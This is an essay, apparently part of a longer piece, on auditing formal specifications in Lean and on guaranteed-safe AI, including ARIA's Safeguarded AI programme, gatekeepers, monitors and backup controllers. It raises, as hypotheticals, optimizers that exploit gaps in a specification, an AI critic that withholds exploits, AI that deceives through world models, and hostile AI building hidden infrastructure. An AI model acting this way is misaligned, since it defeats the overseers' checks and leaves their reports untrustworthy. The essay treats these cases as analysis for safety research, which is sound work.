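A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib doesn't yet define some of the objects the conjecture is about. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 crucial lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, the AI-generated library. Among other things, these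 lines define the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

### What makes a statement long to audit

| Theorem | Unvetted lines behind the statement | Length of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | None | 17 million lines of Lean |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | None | 13 million lines of Lean |
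| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 | Over 10,000 pages on paper |
| Hodge conjecture | More than 10,000 | Statement only |

The amount to audit depends on which concepts Mathlib lacks, and even a theorem with an enormous proof may need none of the missing ones. At a line a minute, one person would need about 12 eight-hour days for the classification and about 21 for the Hodge conjecture. The Hodge estimate may be too high, because the 10,000 lines could include proofs that an auditor can skip. But a single line can take a specialist much longer than a minute, and few people know both Lean and the mathematics.

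Skipping proofs saves a lot of reading. The file that states the classification imports more than 250,000 lines, and the crucial definitions make up only about 2% of them. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool that finds the relevant items automatically. It starts with a theorem's statement and adds every definition the statement mentions, then everything those definitions mention, and so on. It leaves out whatever appears only in proofs, which the kernel has already checked. If the listed items and Mathlib's definitions all mean what they should, so does the theorem's statement.

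The tool reduced 1,963 items to 5 for Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, and 227 to 14 for a theorem about Brownian motion. It removed only 27% on average in a digital signatures project that consisted mostly of definitions. Yanahama and Sannai counted items rather than hours of review, and one remaining definition can be harder to judge than dozens of discarded lemmas. Still, if a stronger optimizer returns a proof of the same statement that is ten times as long, the reduced list stays the same.

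*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader sample of mathematics. The team, which includes Buzzard, read the 207 papers this leading journal had published since 2020 and rated how hard it would be to state each paper's main theorem in Lean. They then wrote 50 of the statements by hand over ten months and invited others to submit formal proofs.

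| Difficulty of stating the theorem | Papers | Statements written | Formal proofs by October 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Mathlib has every definition) | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 | – |
| 5 (the definitions would be a major research project) | 30 | 0 | – |

Only 40 of the 207 theorems needed no new definitions, and 130 were rated level 3 or above. In entire subjects, including symplectic geometry, theorems often can't be stated with what Mathlib has now. The ratings measure the work of writing a statement, but an auditor has to read whatever definitions the writer added.

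How hard a theorem was to state had little to do with how hard it was to prove. All 11 theorems at level 2 had formal proofs by October, compared with 28 of the 36 at level 1. Some of the group theory statements are elementary, but their proofs depend on the whole classification of finite simple groups.

### When a paper and its Lean code differ

An auditor first has to find out which theorem the code proves. OpenAI has 290 results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code omits the main theorem. One of these is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The paper claims to prove the full conjecture, but Buzzard points out that the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but weaker result. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published before finishing some of the formalizations. Someone who knows Lean can usually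 spot such a mismatch by comparing the two statements, without reading either proof.

The Navier–Stokes result has a different kind of mismatch. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI took the formal statement from the DeepMind collection and changed only details such as imports and notation, so the statement existed before the proof. The differences that Bastounis and colleagues found are in the steps leading to the statement.

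One of them concerns a lemma that bounds the derivatives of an equation's solution by derivatives of its input. The paper's proof expands the input as a sum of waves, each with a frequency given by a pair of whole numbers k. It uses four more derivatives of the input than of the solution, which leaves terms that shrink like (1 + |k|)⁻³. Their sum is finite in two dimensions because 3 is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses five more derivatives of the input instead of four, so its terms shrink one power faster. The Lean lemma is therefore weaker, because it requires more of the input.

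Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the final theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who cites the paper's four-derivative bound is relying on something that Lean did not check.

They also give a small example in which the written proof really is wrong. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. A user gave ChatGPT a proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument as a Lean proof that compiled. That factorization is wrong, because when x is 0 the product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. ChatGPT instead found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and used it in a valid proof. The theorem was true, but the code didn't support the user's argument.

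A specification audit is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Someone who plans to reuse the paper's lemmas also has to check that the Lean code proves them as written.

### How often readers misjudge specifications

Researchers often say that people can easily interpret formal specifications, but they have rarely tested this. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from the previous decade that claimed this about temporal logic, none of which had tested it on anyone but their own authors.

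Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 people. Each participant saw the starting position of a simple capture-the-flag game and a specification for one team's plans, and judged whether every plan that met the specification would win. An auditor does much the same when looking for a solution that meets a specification but not its intent.

Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants did well on the valid specifications but usually approved those that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants found one winning plan and stopped looking.

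The specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, so length was not the main problem. Translating them into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong, and there were only 13 of them. The game was new to everyone, so engineers who know their own system well might do better.

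In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied an easier task, translating single formulas between English and linear temporal logic. They began the project after attending a talk that introduced the logic with a mistake neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed.

| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
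| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

A common mistake was to assume that a rule applies at all times when the formula doesn't require it. Suppose a robot has to stop whenever a person is in the room. The formula

person ⇒ stopped

covers only the first moment, while □(person ⇒ stopped) covers every moment. An auditor who reads the first formula as the second will approve a robot that may run people over from the second moment on.

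Small error rates add up over a long specification. If a researcher has a 15% chance of misreading each formula, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of reading all ten formulas in a specification correctly is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. This estimate is probably too low for ordinary specifications, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that earlier students had gotten wrong.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that used ordinary Python instead of temporal logic. The researchers gave 86 programmers short functions, each with an AI-written postcondition, a test that the function's output should always pass. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

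One function returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. An incorrect postcondition for this function rejects the right answer when a shared element appears twice in the first list. Of the programmers who saw this postcondition, 10% noticed the problem, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it.

Adding an explanation in English didn't improve accuracy overall. Explanations that left out part of what the postcondition required made people more confident than no explanation did. More experienced programmers were no more accurate. People took 123 seconds on average when they detected a bad postcondition and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one, so haste may have caused some of the mistakes.

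An "incorrect" postcondition in this experiment rejects some correct outputs. Unintended satisfactions come from the opposite fault, a specification that accepts too much, and the evidence on that fault is less direct. The programmers also rated how completely each postcondition described its function. For the correct postconditions, Kaufman and colleagues compared these ratings with the number of deliberately inserted bugs each postcondition could catch. The correlation was 0.18, so the ratings were only slightly informative.

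Experts with plenty of time do better, but they still miss mistakes. Browning and colleagues reviewed their 50 statements in depth, with a team expert in both Lean and the relevant mathematics. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit the files, and checked the models' reports. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements, or 22%.

In seven other cases, the formal statement matched the paper, but the published theorem was missing an assumption. One theorem gives an upper bound proportional to log ℓ for a quantity that is always positive. The bound is zero when ℓ is 1, so the theorem is false without the assumption that ℓ is at least 2, which the authors presumably took for granted. An auditor who compares a formal statement only with the published text would miss such an omission, or would wrongly object to a formal version that corrects it.

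Experts also leave conventions unstated. For example, a "solution" of a differential equation may have to be smooth, or may only have to satisfy the equation in a weaker, averaged sense. Browning and colleagues sometimes had to ask a paper's authors what they had meant.

Some audits find fewer mistakes. *M2F* (2026) describes a system that formalized whole textbooks. A human expert compared the statement of every theorem it was to prove with the original, and the audit led to no changes. This may be because textbooks tend to define their terms more fully than research papers. But an audit can also find nothing because the auditor missed something. Browning and colleagues learned of their own mistakes only because they ran a second audit.

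### What a successful proof can rule out

Although nobody is known to have checked the sporadic groups, Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement of the classification is correct. For many kinds of mistake, this is a good argument. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list, and mistakes in the list have different effects:

| Mistake in the formal list | Effect on the theorem | Would a proof still be possible? |
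|---|---|---|
| It leaves out a group | False, because that group is a counterexample | No |
| It defines a different group in place of a sporadic one | False, because the real sporadic group is missing | No |
| It includes extra groups | True but weaker | Yes |
| One entry accidentally covers every finite simple group | True but empty | Yes |

A mistake in the definition of a sporadic group would usually be of the second kind, so a proof is strong evidence against it. The last two mistakes make the theorem easier to prove, so a proof doesn't help rule them out.

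Proving the converse, that every group on the list is simple, would help with the third. Any extra group would then have to be simple, and since the real classification is complete, it would belong on the list anyway. But if the definition of the list includes the phrase "or any other finite simple group", both directions are true and the theorem classifies nothing. Someone still has to read the definitions to rule that out.

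How much a success shows also depends on the prover. Suppose that, before anyone attempts a proof, a statement has a 70% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being accidentally false and a 5% chance of being too weak. Suppose also that the prover can always prove the weak version. A success then changes the probabilities as follows:

| The statement is | Before | After a proof by a prover certain to succeed on the intended theorem | After a proof by a prover with a 10% chance of doing so |
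|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 93% | 58% |
| Accidentally false | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Too weak | 5% | 7% | 42% |

When a weak prover solves a hard problem, the most likely explanation may be that the problem was easier than it looked. A strong prover's success is less suspicious, so in this respect a proof from a stronger optimizer is better evidence for its statement.

That holds only if the statement was fixed beforehand. An AI system that also writes the definitions may revise them whenever a proof fails. These revisions remove false statements but keep weak ones, so the 5% in the example could become much larger.

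*AuXSpec* (2026) suggests that a proof can leave most errors for a reader to find. One of its authors checked 300 Lean problems, each containing a program and its specification, against their English descriptions. This review found 21 of the 22 problems with confirmed errors. Proving that the program met its specification exposed only one, because a program can satisfy a specification that contains the same mistake.

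A proof occasionally does help when the formal statement is too weak. A formal version of one of Erdős's problems in the DeepMind collection accidentally included an extra hypothesis. An AI prover called Aristotle solved it without using the hypothesis, so the proof also covered the intended problem. If the proof had used the hypothesis, a person would have had to notice that it didn't belong.

### Ways to make audits cheaper

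An auditor can often check a definition by its consequences instead of reading it. The smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, has 7,920 elements and is the only simple group of that size. If Lean has checked a proof that the library's group is simple and has 7,920 elements, the auditor doesn't need to follow the group's construction. Facts like these are called test lemmas. *Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to supply them with every new definition. Test lemmas and basic results about new definitions together make up 36% of its statements. Test lemmas work best when a few facts determine the object completely, as they do for M₁₁. Otherwise they rule out only the mistakes that someone thought to test for.

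Two people can also formalize a statement independently and have a machine try to prove that their versions agree. If one of them forgot a condition, the proof should fail at that point. The comparison has to be between definitions, because once theorems A and B are both proved, "A if and only if B" is trivially true, even if A is the Riemann hypothesis and B is 1 + 1 = 2. There is no such shortcut for proving that two constructions of M₁₁ give the same group.

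*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) uses AI models to make a similar comparison informally. A judge model checks whether the Lean statement and the textbook's imply each other. If they do, they are equivalent. If only the Lean statement implies the other, it is stronger, which is harmless once it is proved. If the Lean statement doesn't imply the textbook's, it normally fails the test. As a further check, a model that hasn't seen the textbook translates the Lean statement back into English, and another model compares the translation with the original. This second check looks directly for statements that are too weak, which a successful proof can't reveal.

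Independent versions can still share a misunderstanding, especially if similar AI models wrote them. *M2F* uses AI reviewers only to decide what to look at first, because they may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the statements. But Browning and colleagues found mistakes using AI audits, which suggests that models can add a lot to a human review. They prompted the models to test special cases and look for easy proofs or disproofs of the theorems. A false special case gives the human auditor something specific to confirm, which is much easier than searching the whole statement for faults.

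AI tools may also help people write better specifications. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026), seven people translated theorems and their proofs into Lean, with AI tools for half of the problems. The tools raised the probability of a correct result by about 30 percentage points, though with so few people the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 50 points. The tools had no clear effect on the time taken. The participant who relied most on AI got only one of the six problems right.

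Shared libraries probably do the most to reduce the work of auditing. Once experts have vetted the objects in the Hodge conjecture and added them to Mathlib, the conjecture and other theorems about those objects will be about as easy to audit as the Riemann hypothesis. Browning and colleagues added definitions to Mathlib as they went, unless a definition was useful only for one paper. Writing statements before anyone has a proof also spreads the work out. The DeepMind collection already contained the Jacobian conjecture when the counterexample appeared, so nobody had to draft and vet a statement in a hurry.

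AI systems can write definitions much faster than people can vet them. Browning and colleagues are considering using Tau Ceti's definitions to state more of the remaining 157 theorems, but they say every definition would still need careful review. Otherwise, a mistake in one definition could weaken every theorem that uses it.

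## What stronger optimizers demand of guaranteed-safe AI

Reading a given specification takes the same time however strong the optimizer is. But a stronger optimizer finds gaps that a weaker one misses, so the specification has to be more complete. For guaranteed-safe AI, it has to be complete enough for the strongest system anyone will use with it.

Dalrymple and colleagues make the point about completeness when they discuss Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. A stand-in for a vague idea such as harm may match people's judgments in normal situations but not when an AI system optimizes for it. For example, a medical chatbot that gets fewer complaints is usually doing less harm, but one that searches hard for ways to reduce complaints might make the complaint form harder to find.

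### More gaps within reach

We can roughly estimate how much extra auditing this could take. Suppose the optimizer can reach G of the gaps in a specification, and each auditor finds any given gap half the time, which is about how often programmers recognized incorrect postconditions in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. If auditors' mistakes are independent, k audits leave an average of G/2ᵏ of these gaps.

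| Gaps the optimizer can reach | Audits needed to leave fewer than 0.1 on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 14 |

On these assumptions, a thousand times as many reachable gaps requires only three and a half times as many audits, and people can reuse the audited specification for any number of solutions. But there is a real possibility that deep gaps are also harder for auditors to notice, because a gap that only strong search reaches may depend on a combination of conditions that auditors wouldn't think of. Many more audits would then be needed. If each auditor had a 5% chance of finding a given gap, 100 gaps would take 135 audits instead of 10.

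The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on guaranteed-safe AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that AI systems will find a proof checker much harder to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. However, the Dafny program that returned 0 also met its specification in every case.

*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, SoTA Letters, 2026) gives a more impressive example with the same issue. Lean's developers used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. A program that copied every file unchanged would also have that property. People would soon notice if none of their files shrank, but they might miss a failure to shrink one rare kind of file.

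Specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which Dalrymple and colleagues require, also limit the damage. A power company could ask for a plan that keeps the chance of a blackout below 1 in 10,000, rather than the plan with the lowest possible chance. If many ordinary plans qualify, the system can stop at one of them. This helps less when the target is hard to meet. In the vault example, ordinary plans rarely stopped the expert thief, so most of the plans that passed were fakes.

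Ammann proposes requiring a proof that only one solution meets the specification, which would leave the optimizer no choice. A strong system would then have to return the same answer as a weak one, or no answer. But the specification would have to settle every detail that the optimizer now chooses, which is easy for sorting a list and very hard for scheduling a week of deliveries. For programs, people could ask for the shortest one that meets the specification, with ties broken alphabetically, but no general method can prove that a given program is the shortest one that does.

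### The world model needs an audit too

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time listing the threats that worry them and examining each one directly.

A strong planner makes errors in the model more dangerous because it searches for plans that succeed in the model, and some succeed there only because the model is wrong. If engineers estimate from ordinary operation that their model is wrong once in 10,000 steps, the error rate for the plans the planner returns can be far higher. Models also leave things out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

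The main reply is that a model can be cautious instead of exact. Ammann's example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees.

The same approach can work for a robot that shares a corridor with people. If the robot moves at 1 meter per second and can slow down by 2 meters per second every second, it needs half a second and 0.25 meters to stop. Ignoring sensor delays, if it starts braking when a person is 0.25 + 0.5u meters away, where u is the person's maximum speed in meters per second, it will not hit them while it is moving.

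| What the model assumes about people | Distance at which the robot must brake |
|---|---|
| They stand still | 0.25 m |
| They walk at up to 2 m/s | 1.25 m |
| They run at up to 13 m/s, faster than anyone ever has | 6.75 m |

The last model is safe without any theory of where people want to go, and an auditor can check it in a minute. But a robot that stops whenever someone comes within 7 meters isn't much use in a busy hospital. It could move at only 0.2 meters per second, cutting the distance to about 1.3 meters. The middle model allows a faster robot but is wrong about a running child.

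Critics doubt that this approach extends to the cases that matter most. Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that people can build models cautious enough to be true and precise enough to prove anything useful. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, asks what a cautious model of human psychology would look like. People have a top running speed, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on how much a well-chosen message can change their behavior. If a model allowed every possible reaction, the verifier could approve almost no messages.

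Ammann largely accepts this limit. In Ammann's view, guaranteed-safe AI suits power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. But Ammann also presents the approach as a way to use AI systems that may be too manipulative for people to talk to directly. The two positions are compatible if people see only outputs that the verifier has approved. Shah responds by asking how much economically valuable work would be left if AI systems could do only tasks whose outputs people can verify this way.

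Andrew Dickson raises a broader objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Omohundro replied that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and safe design rules. Another participant objected that engineers rely on measurements and generous safety margins, and that nobody could predict from fundamental physics alone how water freezes under pressure.

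Having complete laws of physics doesn't help much if nobody can do the calculations. Omohundro's better argument is that engineers can choose to build things simple enough to verify. Making the robot cautious also addresses part of Dickson's worry about data, since it then doesn't need to predict which way a person will turn. Neither reply helps with a system that has to deal with people and markets as they are.

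### When AI writes the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can write accurate enough models of complicated settings such as the world economy by hand, so they suggest that AI systems write or learn them. They argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But such a model might consist of billions of numbers inside a neural network, which could make it as hard to read as any other AI output.

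They expect that if an AI system learned from human code, the models it writes as programs will be readable by default. The Lean libraries are a reason for caution, because AI-written proofs there tend to be more repetitive than human ones, even though AI systems can learn from Mathlib.

One of their own examples shows what could go wrong. An AI system infers what an old program was supposed to do, writes a new program and proves that the new one does it. Suppose the old program is a payroll system that fails to pay anyone hired on February 29. If the AI system mistakes this bug for an intended rule, it will write a new program that doesn't pay them either and prove that the program follows the rule.

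Ammann therefore opposes fully automating the world models, because an AI system could introduce errors into them, by mistake or to deceive. Instead, AI systems would suggest parts of a model and look for surprising consequences, and people would still be able to audit all of it. The current plan for ARIA's program, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), gives auditing a larger role. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, more depends on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. The program funds tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

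Such tools can reduce an audit to a few specific judgments. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having an AI system find cases where two candidate specifications differ. A person then only has to say which is right in each case. If there are 1,024 candidates and each answer rules out half of those left, ten answers are enough to choose one. However, if every candidate has the same omission, comparing them won't reveal it.

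An AI critic could instead search for outcomes that satisfy a single specification but that people would reject. This is the most promising answer to the problem of completeness, because critics can improve along with optimizers. But the critic needs to be about as good at finding exploits as the optimizer, and a system that strong might not report the best exploit it finds. Ammann would use narrow AI systems as critics. These are easier to trust but may miss exploits that a stronger system would find.

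A readable world model avoids one difficulty of the diamond in the vault. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, a short overview of the field, notes that the approach doesn't require a way to extract what an AI system knows. If the model explicitly tracks the diamond's position, a specification can refer to it directly. But people still have to connect the terms in the model to the things they care about, such as by deciding whether the diamond is still in the vault if someone has ground it to dust there.

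### What people lose when they stop reading outputs

Reading outputs can also reveal mistakes in a specification, as it did for the DeepMind collection and Tan's Dafny problems. If a gatekeeper approves outputs that nobody reads, the people who wrote the specification lose this way of finding mistakes.

Reading a random sample would preserve some of it. People would be looking for gaps, not approving each output, and they would need to find each gap only once, because repairing the specification blocks every later exploit of it. If 1% of outputs exploit a gap and readers recognize half of those they see, a sample of 600 has about a 95% chance of revealing the gap, whether the system produces ten thousand outputs or ten million. Sampling works less well when exploits are rare or well disguised, and it can come too late if a single exploit does irreversible damage.

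Monitoring the system while it runs is another source of feedback. Dalrymple and colleagues would watch for signs that the world model is inaccurate and switch the system off if any appear. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. Monitoring is compatible with having a proof, because the proof applies only if the world model is accurate, which is what the monitor checks. But the objection is fair against anyone who calls the result a guarantee without mentioning that condition.

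Monitoring detects errors in the world model but not gaps in the specification. When the robot leans against the door, the model correctly predicts that the door will stay shut and that no parcels will arrive. The observations match the predictions, so the monitor raises no alarm, and someone still has to notice that the outcome isn't what people wanted.

A monitor also needs something safe to switch to. Turning off a self-driving car's controller on a highway would be dangerous, so Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup. They would approve a system for only a limited time and require a new verification before it continues. Cautious predictions are easier to make over short periods. A person who runs at up to 13 meters per second can be anywhere within 13 meters of where they started after one second, but within 780 meters after a minute.

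Being safe for a short time isn't enough. Suppose a car is 100 meters from a cliff and approaching it at 30 meters per second. It can't go over within the next three seconds. But if its brakes slow it by 6 meters per second every second, it needs 75 meters to stop. After one more second at full speed, it has only 70 meters left and can't avoid the cliff, although it won't reach the edge for another two seconds.

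Ammann describes a design that deals with this. An advanced controller drives a car, and the verifier checks only that a simpler backup controller could still bring the car to safety after the next two steps. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately. The advanced controller can therefore be as strong and as hard to understand as its designers like. The design works when people can specify a safe state and how to return to it. It is much less useful against slow harms that nobody has a way to stop quickly, such as a change in what people believe.

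### Mathematics, DNA and harm

How much these replies achieve depends on the domain:

| | Mathematics | A DNA synthesizer limited to approved sequences | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people audit | A statement and its definitions | The list and a model of the machine | A definition of harm and a model of society |
| What a strong optimizer might exploit | A weak definition or a bug in the checker | A wrongly approved sequence or a hardware fault | Any effect that the definition or the model leaves out |
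| What caution costs | Very little | Useful sequences that nobody has approved yet | Possibly most useful actions |

Hatfield-Dodds thought Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark were asking for DNA synthesizers that prove each sequence safe for humans, which would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that the biosafety board would deal with the biology, and the proof would only have to show that the machine keeps to the board's list.

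But Dalrymple and colleagues' own example is closer to what Hatfield-Dodds criticized. Its world model covers how molecular structures relate to disease, which is far harder to model and audit than a list. An AI system then has to verify that a sequence's risk stays below a limit.

The list is easier to check because it allows so few sequences. There are about 10¹²⁰ possible DNA sequences 200 letters long, so any list leaves out almost all of them, including almost all the harmless ones. Each time a researcher wants a new sequence, the board has to answer the biological question again. A stronger optimizer doesn't make the list harder to check, but it may propose far more new sequences than the board can consider.

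Preventing harm in general is different because the specification has to cover everything the system might affect. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* contrasts protecting a program from the world with protecting the world from a program. A programmer can state, and perhaps prove, that a program never behaves in certain ways whatever input it receives. It is much harder to state that no series of innocent-looking requests from the program will ever trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, because the specification would have to include all the other software on the internet and its bugs.

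Omohundro's strategy is to prove that everything worth protecting, including databases, encryption and hardware, can withstand attack. These separate, bounded proofs would remove the need for an open-ended proof that every AI system is harmless to them. Another participant objected that a hostile AI system could build its own infrastructure in a hidden location. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem, and he expects the danger to be greatest before everything is protected this way.

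Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the difficulty of specifying correct behavior is fundamental, not just practical. Young also shows that even simple versions of an AI system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. That result alone doesn't rule out a gatekeeper, because yes answers to problems in NP have certificates that a gatekeeper can check efficiently, though the AI system would have to supply them. Specifying harm correctly is a bigger obstacle than checking proofs.

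### ARIA's program in late 2026

ARIA runs the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice, a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original aim was to show that AI systems behind a gatekeeper could do valuable work, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind one.

The program has since changed course. In November 2025 ARIA dropped a plan to spend £18 million on developing specialized AI systems, because general-purpose models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills. It moved the money to tools for modeling and proof. ARIA later canceled a planned funding round for physical applications. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make risky AI systems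 openly available. Ammann, who has taken over as director, now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely.

A gatekeeper protects only against the systems that people put behind it. Hatfield-Dodds had made the related point that anyone can turn an AI system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing what it says.

ARIA now concentrates on cybersecurity, which fits Omohundro's strategy of proving that the targets are secure. It is spending £22 million on eight projects, whose targets range from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Verified software can withstand serious attack. In an earlier American program, expert attackers failed to break a helicopter's verified flight-control software. But verification has been extremely slow. According to SoTA Letters, the verified operating-system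 kernel seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, AI models produced verified code for 82% of tasks in one language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed-safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied that this was unfair because the proposal was less than a year old. The cybersecurity projects could provide a demonstration, but only of the part that critics dispute least. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to build verified software. The disputed part is still at the research stage. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists the theory teams, which aim to develop a language for cautious models of many different domains.

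Ammann writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". ARIA's cybersecurity teams work in eight-week cycles, and in each one an independent group attacks what they have built. If an attack succeeds against a component whose proof is valid, the specification or its assumptions left something out.
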